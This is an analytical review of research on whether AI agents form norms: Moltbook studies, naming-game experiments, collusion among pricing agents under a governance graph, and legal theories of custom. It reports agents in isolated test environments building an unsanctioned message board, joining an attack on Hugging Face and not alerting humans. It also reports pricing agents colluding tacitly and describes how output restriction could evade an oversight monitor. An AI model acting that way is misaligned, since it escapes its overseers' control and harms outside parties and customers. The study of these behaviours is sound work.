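Ning Li's evidence about particular episodes is more persuasive. None of the six themes that made Moltbook famous started with a clearly autonomous account. The first posts about AI consciousness, a mock religion called Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency all came from accounts with irregular timing. Another theme, calling one's owner "my human", appeared in 17.2 per cent of posts before the outage. In its instruction file, Moltbook suggested that agents share something they had "helped your human with", so agents may have picked up the phrase from the file rather than from each other.

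A few scripts also wrote a large share of the comments. Four accounts produced 131,399 comments, about 32 per cent of those Ning Li had collected by then, nearly all on 5 February. When several of these accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. The four soon almost stopped commenting, but flooding continued to distort comment counts. In the October 2026 version of their study, De Marzo and colleagues identified 33,578 flooded posts, which made up less than 1 per cent of all posts but held about 10 million comments, roughly half of those stored. Anyone who counted comments as support for a rule would therefore have included many written by scripts.

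Genuine agents seldom met the same partner twice, so they had little chance to learn what any partner expected. Ning Li mapped who commented on whose posts and found that 85.9 per cent of first contacts happened because a new post with few votes appeared in an agent's feed. Mentions accounted for 0.8 per cent. Only 1.09 per cent of the links ran in both directions, compared with 20 to 30 per cent in typical human networks. Of 629 agents that looked autonomous in the first days, 474 posted nothing in the later part of the study.

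But human steering doesn't by itself rule out a norm. Among people, somebody usually proposes a practice before it spreads. If an owner had an agent post a warning, and thousands of other agents became careful because of what they saw on the forum, that would be a norm among agents even though a human stated it first. The sceptics' stronger argument is that few agents seem to adopt anything from the others.

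### Warnings in reply to instructions

Manik and Wang (2026) did report, in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, that agents on the platform correct each other. They analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from an archive covering 14,490 agents to find out how often agents urge others to act and how the others respond. Ruan's label "proto-emergent" is based on this study, which is disputed. The study's subject is similar to the example of strangers' commands.

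Manik and Wang counted a post as action-inducing if it contained at least one term from their list of words that tend to prompt action, such as "run", "execute", "must" and "how to". They found 7,173 such posts, or 18.4 per cent of the total. They also sorted comments by keywords, using "good idea" to identify endorsements and "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this" to identify norm enforcement. Most comments fit no category, endorsements outnumbered warnings, and insults were rare. Replies to action-inducing posts contained a larger share of warnings than replies to other posts, and a slightly smaller share of endorsements.

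The figure of 18.4 per cent is weak evidence of danger. The word list includes "do", "use" and "should", so a post that reads "we should all rest more" would count. The size of the difference in warnings is also unclear, since Manik and Wang give neither percentages nor a test statistic for it in the text of their results. They probably saw only a small part of the conversation. Their archive held about one comment for every seven posts, whereas Li and colleagues counted more than six comments per post in a similar period.

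Ruan cautions, based on Ning Li's findings, that the feed and the broadcast style of posting may make contact between agents look denser than it is. If the feed merely showed instructions to more agents, it would raise the number of replies but not the proportion that are warnings. To produce Manik and Wang's result, it would have to show instructions disproportionately to cautious agents. Broadcasting matters more, because an agent that posts a command and never returns to the thread won't read the warning or learn from it.

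Shared training is a simpler explanation for the warnings. If the agents' models learned caution about unknown code in training, posts with commands would draw more warnings even if no agent was influenced by how the others reacted. To show a norm, a study would have to find that agents warn more, or obey fewer commands, after seeing others do so. Manik and Wang found behaviour that could enforce a norm, but they acknowledge that they could not observe whether any agent carried out an instruction. They therefore could not tell whether the warnings changed what agents did.

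### Eight months of Moltbook

Studies of the first two weeks might have come too early. The October version of De Marzo and colleagues' study covers about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from 27 January to 6 October 2026. They applied methods earlier researchers had used on Reddit and Twitter, and found that agents collectively behave much like people. A few posts and submolts attract most of the activity, and a ten-hour-old post gets new comments at roughly a tenth the rate of a one-hour-old post.

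The study also found differences between Moltbook and Reddit. Upvotes on Reddit grow in proportion to the length of a discussion, but on Moltbook they grow more slowly, roughly as the length raised to the power 0.79. A Moltbook discussion ten times as long therefore has only about six times as many upvotes. As discussions grow, they get more direct replies to the original post, but the chains of replies don't get longer. The longest chain typically has three steps.

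None of this tests for norms, because attention can concentrate on a few posts when agents prefer whatever is already popular, without any agent expecting anything of the others. De Marzo and colleagues attribute the patterns to agents that follow majorities and copy one another. This can be true alongside Li and colleagues' finding, though the two seem to conflict, since an agent may choose popular posts to reply to and still write the same kind of reply everywhere.

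Their figures on votes are more relevant to the sceptics' case. Downvotes made up only 0.31 per cent of 13.5 million votes, and 1.3 per cent of the posts with comments had received one. A downvote is the easiest way to express disapproval on the site. Agents can also object in a comment, but if norms with penalties were common on Moltbook, agents would probably downvote more often.

Cooperation on specific tasks also seems to be rare. Ruan reports that Yee and Sharma found agents on Moltbook succeeded at 6.7 per cent of cooperative tasks. He accepts this as detectable coordination, but says institutions could rely on it only if the rate were above 25 per cent. He set that threshold himself, and it is not an established standard. Even so, the low success rate supports the sceptics more than it supports him.

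### Conventions in the laboratory

Experiments can remove the problems that make Moltbook hard to interpret. The experimenter knows that no person is prompting the agents, decides which agents interact and can repeat the experiment. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran such an experiment using the naming game, a standard model of how groups come to share a word.

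In each round, two agents from the group each pick a name without knowing the other's choice, and they succeed if the names match. Each agent remembers its past plays and uses them to guess what its next partner will choose. Nobody announces a correct name, and no agent sees the whole group. At first the choices are mixed and most rounds fail. If one name happens to succeed slightly more often, more agents remember it and play it again, so it succeeds even more often. Ashery and colleagues found that groups of language-model agents arrived at one name that everyone used.

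The groups also showed a collective bias, favouring certain names even when single agents had shown no preference. This can happen if agents choose evenly between two names at first, but are slightly more likely to switch to one of them after a failed round. That difference wouldn't show up in a test of first choices, but it would accumulate over many rounds until most groups settled on the same name. So a convention that agents reach by themselves may still reflect a bias in the underlying model.

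Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents, which always played a rival name whatever their partners did. A large enough minority of them overturned the established convention. A simplified version of the game shows why there is a tipping point. Suppose everyone plays A except for a committed share c of the agents, who always play B. Each ordinary agent remembers what its last three partners played and picks the name it saw more often. If B makes up a share q of all plays, at least two of the three remembered plays are B with probability 3q² − 2q³. The share of B in the next round is then

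c + (1 − c)(3q² − 2q³).

With a committed minority of 10 per cent, B spreads to about 17 per cent of plays and stops there. With 12 per cent, it keeps growing until everyone plays B. The tipping point is one ninth, or about 11 per cent. If agents remember five plays instead of three, the tipping point rises to between 16 and 17 per cent, because a longer memory makes a few odd encounters easier to ignore.

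Among people, estimates vary widely. Ashery and colleagues cite controlled experiments that support a threshold of 25 per cent, studies of gender conventions in corporate leadership that propose 30 to 40 per cent, and cases in which 0.3 per cent was enough to start a change in language or social practice. The lower values matter on a site where one person can run many accounts, and the average owner in Wiz's data had 88. In a community of 1,000 active agents, one such owner would control just under 9 per cent and would fail in the simplified game, but two acting together would succeed.

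The experiment shows that agents can form conventions, despite the doubts that the sceptics' reading of Moltbook might raise. It doesn't show that agents form norms in Bicchieri's sense, because both players gain by matching and neither is tempted to break the convention. A test of norms would need a game in which agents gain by cheating, as in the example of the forum that slows down when agents flood it.

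More recent experiments add to the evidence that agents conform. De Marzo and colleagues cite their own 2026 work, also in Science Advances, in which agents coordinated by following the majority in groups larger than people can typically manage. They also cite findings that agents conform in the way social impact theory describes for people, where the pressure to conform depends on how many others hold a view, how close they are and how important they are. Conformity is one part of a norm because it makes conduct depend on what others do, but an agent that merely joins the majority still has no view about what others ought to do.

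### The message board of July 2026

The most striking evidence against the sceptics came from agents that were not meant to interact. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber capabilities of many agents, each in its own isolated environment. The agents found a way to leave messages for one another and built what the investigators call an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

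The main account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the board over 7 to 13 July.

Tomer Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, compares the agents with people who lose their usual means of communication in a disaster. Simon works in security at Microsoft and previously studied how crowds share information in emergencies. He didn't see the original records and relies on the published investigations. According to his account, more than fifty agents were using the board within a few hours, and they eventually exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They developed several common practices:

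- They used lasting names for themselves, a standard form for replies, and separate mailboxes.
- They began their messages with the same letters, so that the messages appeared at the top of the list.
- They used the words HOLD, VETO and STOP, and marked who owned what, to manage resources they shared.
- After one agent had accidentally posed as another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. About nineteen published the keys needed to check a signature.

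Agents copied some practices from each other and invented others independently. One agent came to direct hundreds of others, though no person had given it that role.

The common opening letters are a convention in the strict sense, because an agent that left them out would only have made its messages harder to find. The veto comes closer to a norm, because an agent that respects one gives up an action it had planned when another agent objects. At least one veto stopped a proposed action. But the record also shows that the shared practices sometimes broke down and agents overwrote each other's work. Simon says that showing these were enforced norms would require a systematic analysis of how far agents complied and how they responded to violations.

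The practices also rested partly on a mistake. One agent asserted that a grader would read the records of the agents' work to check whether they had solved the task legitimately. Others agreed, and the group spent much of its effort preparing for a check that didn't exist. Signatures showed who had made a claim, but not whether it was true. A norm can be well established among agents and still include a false belief, so a body that received the norm would need to check for one.

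According to Greenblatt's dates, the agents used the board for about a week. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the web version of METR's report, gives the investigation's scope as 26 June to 13 July, which begins before the agents started using the board. Some agents refused to join in, and a handful considered alerting a person, but none did so.

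In an earlier case, which began in May, OpenAI agents doing web research left about 17,000 edits on a disused programming wiki, under more than 3,700 names they had chosen for themselves. When a moderator began deleting their pages, the agents adopted a shared way of naming backup copies.

Unlike the members of an open community, these agents all belonged to one company. Practices that several agents invented separately may therefore reflect common training as much as mutual influence. OpenAI suggests that the tendency to open such channels came from training the models to work in groups. The evidence also has limits. OpenAI could redact the investigators' report, although METR states that, except where noted, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. The investigators used AI tools to read the messages, and Simon passes on their warning that this may have exaggerated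 how well the agents coordinated.

### Memory, shared tasks and repeated contact

Agents formed conventions in the naming game and on the July board but showed little sign of doing so on Moltbook. These settings differ in three conditions.

| Setting | Record of past dealings | Shared task | Contact | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moltbook | Some agents have their own memory; the community has no shared one | None | Mostly one-off | Common habits and topics, with little sign of adaptation |
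| Naming game | Each agent remembers its past plays | Match the partner's choice | Many rounds within one group | One convention for the whole group |
| July message board | Messages stayed on the board for others to read | A difficult test that all of them faced | Frequent messages over about a week | Several conventions and some rules for shared resources |

Memory is the condition with the clearest role. In the naming game, an agent without memory would guess afresh every round, so past success could not give any name an advantage. On the July board, each agent's memory ended with its run, but the written messages remained, so later agents could learn practices from earlier ones. Li and colleagues attribute the lack of consensus on Moltbook to the absence of shared social memory.

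Simon considers the task more important. He argues that Moltbook gave its agents nothing they had to accomplish together, whereas the agents in July had a hard problem and a reason to share what they knew. As some support, he also cites Zerhoudi and colleagues, who found that most conversation on Moltbook was hollow and that agents rarely returned to their own threads, but conceded that this changed when the agents received different instructions.

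But agents can share a task and communicate a great deal without settling on a way of working together. Simon himself cites Silo-Bench, a set of problems in which each agent holds only part of the information. In more than 1,600 runs, agents communicated actively but often failed to combine what they knew. Groups of fifty or more solved none of the hardest problems. Yee and Sharma's figure of 6.7 per cent is similar evidence.

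Repeated contact is harder to assess, because no study has varied it while holding the rest constant. In both positive cases, memory, a shared task and repeated contact occurred together, so it is unclear which is necessary. The agents in July also had common training, which Moltbook's mixed population lacked. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to run the same agents with and without a shared record, and with fixed and changing partners.

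The sceptics' argument is therefore strong for Moltbook as it has been so far, but weaker for agents in general. OpenClaw agents can already remember past dealings, but on Moltbook most of them lack a common task and partners they meet again. Agents that take jobs from one another in a marketplace, or maintain the same piece of software, would have both, so norms are more likely to form among them than among agents that reply once on a forum and move on.

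## The argument for setting rules from above

AI agents that set output or prices for rival firms deal with the same competitors every day, and the firms all earn more if none of them competes hard. These agents have the repeated contact and shared interest that most agents on Moltbook lack, so they could easily develop common practices at the expense of the firms' customers. Some researchers conclude that safety shouldn't depend on which norms agents happen to develop, and that someone outside the population should write the rules, monitor the agents and penalize violations.

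Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutional AI* that developers can't guarantee safety by training or instructing each agent. Training may leave a model with goals nobody intended, and a capable model may set written principles aside when they obstruct its goals. Even agents that behave well on their own may coordinate harmfully when they interact. Pierucci and colleagues therefore want to govern agents through external consequences, which don't require anyone to know what goes on inside a model.

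Pierucci and colleagues don't expect informal norms to do this job. People follow norms partly out of moral commitment or concern for their reputation, and the researchers think AI systems may have no reliable equivalent.

### From norms to rules with penalties

Pierucci and colleagues use Crawford and Ostrom's grammar of institutions, in which a norm states who must or must not do what, and under which conditions. "Agents on this forum must not recommend strangers' commands" is a norm. Adding "or else they lose posting rights for a week" makes it a rule. An instruction in an agent's prompt is only a norm, because it has no such penalty attached. This definition of "norm" is looser than Bicchieri's, because it doesn't require anyone to expect anything of anyone else.

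The penalty has to outweigh what an agent gains by breaking the rule. In the earlier example of a forum that slows down, flooding earns an owner 1 more than holding back, whatever the other agent does. A certain fine of more than 1 therefore makes holding back the better choice, even for an agent that expects the others to flood. If the monitor catches only half of the violations, the fine has to exceed 2. In general, deterrence requires

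probability of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ gain from the violation.

Pierucci and colleagues claim that this approach also scales better than checking the agents themselves. Among 1,000 agents there are 499,500 pairs that might behave badly together. A set of rules needs checking only once, they argue, and each extra agent adds only one more to monitor. This overstates the advantage, because the check includes whether penalties exceed the gains from violations, and those gains can change with the number of agents and what they have learned to do together.

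### How the governance graph works

The central device is a governance graph, a public map of the standings an agent can have and the events that move it between them. A companion paper, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), presents a graph with five standings for firms in a simulated market.

| State | How a firm gets there | Consequence | Way back to Active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
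| Active | Every firm starts here | Normal trading | |
| Warning | The monitor detects a likely violation | A public notice, at no cost | The warning expires |
| Fined | Problems continue after the warning | Loss of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200 | A clean record or earned credits |
| Credited | A fined firm uses its credits | A short period of rehabilitation | The period ends |
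| Suspended | Coordination persists | No production for a fixed time, such as five rounds | The suspension expires |

A firm earns a credit after two consecutive rounds of recovery and can hold at most three. Each credit it spends lowers its fine by one level, but it gets no relief while the market remains too concentrated.

A machine-readable file called the manifest lists the states, the permitted moves between them and the size of each penalty. Two programs apply it. The Oracle, which uses no language model, reads the public record of what firms produced and opens a case when its formulas indicate a likely violation. The Controller checks that the manifest allows the proposed move, then imposes the warning, fine or suspension. Neither program directly changes a firm's production decision, except that a suspended firm can't produce.

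At the start of each round, every agent receives a notice with its own standing, the other firm's standing and advice on how to recover. The agents then choose their output, the Oracle and Controller act, and the market sets prices. The Controller records every move it makes or blocks in a log that allows additions but no deletions. Each entry identifies the case and includes a digital fingerprint of the manifest, so an auditor can check which rules were in force. Pierucci and colleagues also want dashboards that let human regulators follow these events across many agents.

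### A worked example of collusion

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested the graph in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. They started from a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which language-model agents ran two firms that each sold two products. The agents divided the products between themselves, though nobody told them to collude and they couldn't send each other messages.

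With the numbers from that experiment, the price of each product is 100 minus half the total output. Suppose Firm 1 can make product A for 40 and product B for 50, while Firm 2 has the opposite costs. If the firms compete, each produces the amounts that earn it the most given the other's output. If they divide the market, each makes only its cheaper product.

| Situation | Output of cheaper product per firm | Output of other product per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
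| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition | 46.7 | 26.7 | 63.3 | 1,444 |
| Market division | 60 | 0 | 70 | 1,800 |

Either firm could earn even more by breaking the division. If Firm 1 kept making 60 units of A and also made 20 units of B, it would earn 2,000, while Firm 2 would earn only 1,200. If both did this, each would earn 1,400, less than under competition. The division therefore lasts only if each firm limits its output in the other's market. Together the firms gain about 711 per round from dividing the market, but their customers lose about 889 through higher prices and lower output.

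The penalties in the graph are large compared with these gains. Dividing the market earns each firm an extra 356 per round, and the lowest fine is 630, or 35 per cent of the 1,800 profit. That fine would deter a firm if it applied in at least 56 per cent of the rounds with collusion. A fine of the whole profit would need to apply in only 20 per cent of them.

### What the experiment found

The experiment compared three conditions. In the first, agents tried to maximise profit. In the second, their prompts also contained a written "constitution" that prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that someone might be monitoring them. The third used the enforced graph.

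Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used three models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both firms ran on the same model in three configurations and on different models in the other three. Each of the six configurations had 15 runs per condition, for a total of 90 runs per condition and 270 overall.

They measured collusion by how far concentration and specialisation exceeded their competitive levels. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product. In the example above, it is about 0.54 under competition and 1 under full division, an excess of 86 per cent. Specialisation is the standard deviation of a firm's output across the two products divided by its average output. In the example, it rises from 0.27 to 1, an excess of 267 per cent. They sorted runs into tiers from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). A run reaches tier 4 if concentration exceeds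 the competitive level by more than 80 per cent or specialisation does by more than 150 per cent, so the example qualifies on both measures. Somewhat lower values also qualify if both measures are high.

| Result | No governance | Rules in the prompt | Enforced graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 1 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Runs in tier 2 | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
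| Runs in tier 3 | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The graph lowered the average tier in all six configurations. A test that treats each configuration as a single observation gives p = 0.031, the lowest possible with six configurations. The constitution had mixed effects. With Grok-4 Fast in both firms, the average tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but with GPT-5 Mini it rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

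The threat of fines alone didn't stop the agents from coordinating. The Controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and took at least one action in 81 of the 90 runs. It suspended firms only 12 times and blocked another 244 requests for suspension because the coordination hadn't lasted long enough. About a quarter of the governed runs still ended in tier 3 or 4.

The experiment leaves some doubt about why collusion fell, because the notices told agents to diversify their production and no condition gave them the same notices without the fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also tuned the graph in preliminary runs but used a single fixed wording of the constitution. A better constitution, repeated each round with feedback, might have narrowed the gap between the two.

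It is also unclear how much customers gained. The Oracle penalised concentration and specialisation, which also determined the tiers. A firm could improve its score without lowering prices by spreading its output across both products. Total profits were 16 per cent lower than with no governance, but fines account for some of that. The results do not include the prices customers paid.

### Whether written rules can be enough

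Experiments with pricing agents broadly support the claim that penalties work better than warnings. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, used DeepSeek-V3.1 agents and an index on which 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price. With a prompt that encouraged high prices, the index was 0.57. A warning about monitoring lowered it to 0.24, and a penalty that grew with the overcharge lowered it to 0.08. The agents had access only to the change in their profits, not to the penalty formula, so a public manifest may not be necessary for deterrence. Adding a third seller with random prices had the largest effect, pushing the index below 0. Each result comes from seven runs with one model.

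Penalties also have to be large enough. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes an experiment in which another language model, the "Warden", set the fines. These were usually a few per cent of profits, and collusion hardly changed. The fines in the Cournot experiment started at 35 per cent, which probably explains much of the difference. In the Warden study's main model, an instruction to avoid collusion raised average prices from 1.67 to 1.90 because the agents set them less rationally, even though the firms' profits fell. GPT-5.4 responded better to such instructions, so the failure of written rules may partly reflect weak models.

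Rules written into a prompt have worked in other settings. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) reports 5,280 simulated episodes in which a constitution in the prompt and an enforced guard that tracked where information came from each reduced violations to zero. A simpler guard let through 22 violations that the tracking guard prevented, so enforcement can fail when it is poorly designed.

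Results from the two-firm market may also overstate how readily agents collude. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), increasing the number of agents from two to five prevented coordination throughout the experiment. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) cautions that principles taken from human institutions may not work for agents and proposes testing them as hypotheses. Sanctions that escalate from warning to suspension have passed one such test, in a small market.

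### A norm that no body should adopt

Collusion shows why it would be dangerous to give every emergent norm authority. In the worked example, both firms' agents would endorse dividing the market because both firms profit from it, but the customers who pay for it aren't members of the agent community. A channel that measured only the agents' support for a practice would produce a recommendation in favor of this one. The governing body therefore has to consider whom a practice harms, and it must be free to prohibit practices reported to it.

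It is less certain whether the agents in the Cournot experiment had a norm in Bicchieri's sense. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that collusion depends on how agents would react to a rival that deviates, which high prices alone can't show. A divided market alone can't show it either. If Firm 1 stays out of product B only because its costs are higher there, nobody is enforcing the division. If it stays out because it expects Firm 2 to retaliate, the two agents share an expectation that supports the practice.

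An experiment by Fish and colleagues, which Garra describes, comes closer to showing such expectations. They reset GPT-4 pricing agents to an earlier point and replaced the agents' notes with text expressing concern about a price war, and the agents then charged more. This suggests that fear of retaliation can hold prices up. It doesn't show that the agents thought their rivals *ought* to keep prices high, so "harmful practice" is the safer description. A governance body has reason to stop the practice either way, because of the harm it does.

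Existing law may not prevent collusion among AI agents. According to *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, major economies prohibit explicit agreements to collude but largely permit tacit collusion, partly on the assumption that people find it hard to sustain. If agents can sustain it easily, that assumption fails, and a report about their behaviour could be the first step towards prohibiting tacit collusion. The paper itself proposes that agents pass a behavioural test before they make market decisions.

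### Shared rules as part of a society

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* gives a different reason for setting rules from above. It lists rules set by the host platform as one of four requirements for a society of agents. The other three are that agents have their own objectives, make their own decisions, and interact in large numbers over a long period. The paper argues that no existing system fully meets all four. It describes Moltbook as strong on scale, but finds limited evidence that its agents decide independently or have stable objectives of their own.

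On this account, emergent norms grow within a framework that somebody else supplies. Moltbook's voting system and posting limits, for instance, shape which practices can spread there. But the definition doesn't settle how much a host should control. The paper warns that very strict rules can suppress the agents' autonomy and prevent collective behaviour from emerging. A host that prevented every unplanned practice would stop some harmful ones, but it would also stop useful ones, such as warning against strangers' commands.

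The paper also expects hosts to learn from what agents do. If agents in a prediction market copied early bets, for example, the host could delay publishing them. The host would still set the rules, but would change them in response to the agents' behaviour.

### What the rules fail to foresee

A governance graph can penalise only behaviour its designers thought to describe. The Cournot Oracle looks for four patterns: firms that change output together, firms whose output stays unusually similar, high concentration and high specialisation. It doesn't check whether firms restrict total output, though the written constitution explicitly prohibits this.

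The worked example shows how much this could miss. Suppose both firms keep their competitive product mix but cut all output by about 18 per cent, so that each makes 38.2 units of its cheaper product and 21.8 of the other. The price rises to 70, the same cartel price as when they divide the market, and each firm earns 1,582 instead of 1,444. Market shares and specialisation stay at their competitive levels, so the run would count as tier 0. The Oracle might detect the change if both firms cut output sharply in the same round, but not if they did so gradually or at different times, and the log would then contain no violation.

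Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) adds that a constraint can push agents onto alternative paths nobody anticipated. Enforcement may therefore help create the next harmful practice, which the current rules don't describe.

The graph also cannot record that agents have found a better way of doing something. Its states record only whether an agent has complied, and its credits reward only recovery from a violation. If agents on a forum began to warn each other about a new attack, a detector for simultaneous changes might even flag them for acting together.

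Penalties also depend on a stable identity. The two firms in the experiment couldn't leave and return under new names, but on Moltbook an owner with many accounts could switch to another after a suspension. Pierucci and colleagues' approach would need a reliable link between agents and their owners to work there.

### Monitoring as a substitute for a channel

Defenders of rules from above can reply that better monitoring solves the problem of unforeseen behaviour. Pierucci and colleagues propose two lines of future work that would help. In "adversarial governance", testers would search a graph for loopholes, such as thresholds that agents can evade. In "meta-governance", researchers would compare many graphs with their outcomes and train a model to predict which designs work. People could then revise the manifest, and the fingerprints in the log would show which version applied to each decision.

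This reply is strong because rule-makers can learn from a practice without treating it as legitimate. The police, for example, can study how thieves work without consulting them on the law of theft. Monitoring also partly addresses Ruan's concern that norms among agents remain invisible to people unless an institution collects them.

But monitoring finds only what someone has decided to look for. Testers who search for loopholes in a rule against market division may never ask whether warnings on a forum deserve wider use. A model that learns which graphs reduce concentration will still miss restricted output. Customers could report rising prices and owners could report useful new habits that monitoring missed, but the proposal gives them no procedure for doing so.

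There is also no requirement that anyone act on what the monitoring reveals. Pierucci and colleagues keep the graph fixed while agents operate under it and leave later revision to its designers. A host might also prefer to use the information for its own benefit. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* suggests that a shopping platform whose agents trust each other's recommendations could display more agent-written reviews to increase sales. The same observation could reveal that agents are easy to mislead, which the platform would have less reason to publicise.

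The proposal therefore supplies about half of a channel. Its log and dashboards are a standing procedure for getting some observations to people who can change the rules. It lacks a way to report practices that no detector covers, and a duty for the rule-makers to answer. Both could fit into the existing design. The log could hold an entry for each reported practice, and the rule-makers would have to record within a set time whether they adopt it, prohibit it or leave it alone, with their reasons. This would give the agents' norms no authority, because the rule-makers would remain free to reject any practice. They could prohibit a cartel and adopt a warning about a dangerous command through the same procedure.

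## The argument for recognising rules that communities make themselves

Rule-makers who are free to reject any reported practice will sometimes reject a good one because they don't see what it is for. In the forum example, where agents warn each other about strangers' commands, the regular posters have seen many such commands and their effects, while a ministry official may have seen none. Some legal and political theorists conclude that the people who live under a rule often know best whether it works, and that institutions should recognise a community's settled practices before writing their own rules.

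The idea of recognising rules that communities make themselves is much older than AI. Courts have enforced customs for centuries, and fishing villages have governed themselves by their own rules. Their experience suggests when recognition works and how much it depends on conditions that AI agents may not share.

### Hart's rule of recognition

In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a society with no legislature, courts or officials. Its members have only "primary" rules, which tell them what they must or must not do, and they uphold these rules by putting pressure on each other. Hart thought only a small, close-knit community in a stable environment could live this way, and that in any other community the lack of official rules would cause three problems.

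An agent on the forum, for instance, might wonder whether the norm covers an installation command that OpenClaw's own maintainers posted, and no text or official can settle the question. Hart calls this defect uncertainty. The rules are also static, because members have no way to change them deliberately. If attackers began to hide instructions in images, the agents would have to wait for a new habit to form and become an expectation. And when two agents disagree about whether a post broke the norm, nobody has the power to decide, so the dispute can continue indefinitely.

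Hart was thinking of societies in which customs grow slowly. Agents can develop them much faster, as on the OpenAI message board of July 2026, where common practices appeared within days. Slow change may therefore be less of a problem among agents than uncertainty, because a newcomer can't assume that last week's practice still holds.

Hart's remedy is to add "secondary" rules, which are about the primary ones. Rules of change give someone the power to introduce and repeal rules. Rules of adjudication give someone the power to decide whether a member has broken one. A *rule of recognition* resolves the uncertainty by specifying a feature that conclusively marks a suggested rule as a rule of the group. That feature might be inclusion on an official list, enactment by a particular body, long customary practice or a court's decision.

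If an agent collected the forum's norms in a pinned post, the post would only describe them until the other agents treated it as the proper way to settle doubts. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Spring 2019* (2019) explains that a rule of recognition can't get its authority from another legal rule, because people use it to work out which rules are law. It exists because people accept it. Meta could announce that Moltbook recognises its agents' norms, but the announcement would achieve little if moderators ignored those norms.

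In these terms, the missing channel is the lack of a rule of recognition that treats a practice among agents as a source of rules. Meta, the OpenClaw Foundation and national regulators all have ways of telling which rules are theirs. A posting limit is a Moltbook rule because the platform publishes it, and an EU regulation is law because the EU's legislature passed it. But a practice among agents has no official standing with any of these bodies, however regularly the agents follow it.

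A rule of recognition would go further than a channel, which only obliges a body to respond. It would make any practice that passed its test binding, without case-by-case approval. Hart notes that legal systems limit the risk by ranking their sources of law, commonly with custom below statute. Moltbook could do the same by treating an established practice as binding until the platform publishes a rule against it.

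### How courts admit custom

American commercial law has long had such a test. Section 1-303 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute that the states have enacted with small variations, covers the use of trade practice in interpreting contracts. New York's version, as published by the State Senate, defines a "usage of trade" as a practice observed so regularly in a place, vocation or trade that a party is justified in expecting it in the transaction at hand. The same section of the Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* requires the existence and scope of a usage to be proved as facts, so a judge can't just assume them. Express terms outrank a usage, so parties who dislike a custom can exclude it from their contract.

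A dispute over asphalt in Hawaii shows how much a trade custom can matter. The paving company Nanakuli had agreed to pay Shell's posted price at the time of delivery. In 1974 Shell raised that price from $44 to $76 a ton. Nanakuli argued that suppliers on Oahu customarily kept the old price for work a paver had already bid on, although the pricing clause did not mention this practice. A jury agreed with Nanakuli, and the trial judge set the verdict aside. A federal appeals court reinstated it in 1981, so Shell had to honour the custom.

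The UCC's test concerns only what people can expect others to do, which Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation. Buyers who always find extra licence terms inside the box come to expect them, but they may still think sellers ought to stop.

International law has a stricter test. The Statute of the International Court of Justice describes custom as a general practice that states accept as law. The need for acceptance as law was decisive in the *Lotus* case of 1927, which followed a fatal collision between a French and a Turkish ship. Turkey prosecuted a French officer, and France objected that states customarily left such cases to the home country of the accused officer's ship. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that even if states had usually refrained from prosecuting, this would show a custom only if they had done so out of a sense of duty.

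The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969. Denmark and the Netherlands cited about fifteen examples of states drawing seabed boundaries at equal distances from their coasts. The Court found no custom, because the states might have chosen this method for convenience. It also said that a short period of practice doesn't necessarily prevent a new custom from forming, which would matter for norms that agents develop in weeks.

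Suppose the forum's agents all refuse strangers' commands because their models learned caution in training. This could count as a usage under the commercial test, since an owner could justifiably expect it, but it wouldn't pass the international test, because the agents don't refuse out of a shared sense of obligation. The commercial test seems adequate for deciding what an owner could reasonably have relied on, for example in a dispute over damage from a command that another agent recommended. A body that wants to bind agents whose owners never agreed to anything has more reason to use the stricter international test.

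International law also exempts a state from a custom if the state openly and persistently objected while the custom was forming. An owner could make a similar objection on an agent's behalf, but only if someone told owners that a norm was forming.

### Whether merchants really had customs

The commercial test assumes that trades have customs for courts to find. In *The Questionable Empirical Basis of Article 2's Incorporation Strategy* (1999), the American legal scholar Lisa Bernstein examined this assumption using the records of merchant associations in trades including hay, grain, textiles and silk. From the late nineteenth century, these associations had tried to write down their members' customs. Merchants often disagreed about what the practice was, even on common terms, and practices differed from place to place. If uniform customs had existed, recording them should have been mostly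 clerical work. Bernstein concluded that usages of trade, in the UCC's sense, may not consistently exist even in fairly close-knit merchant communities.

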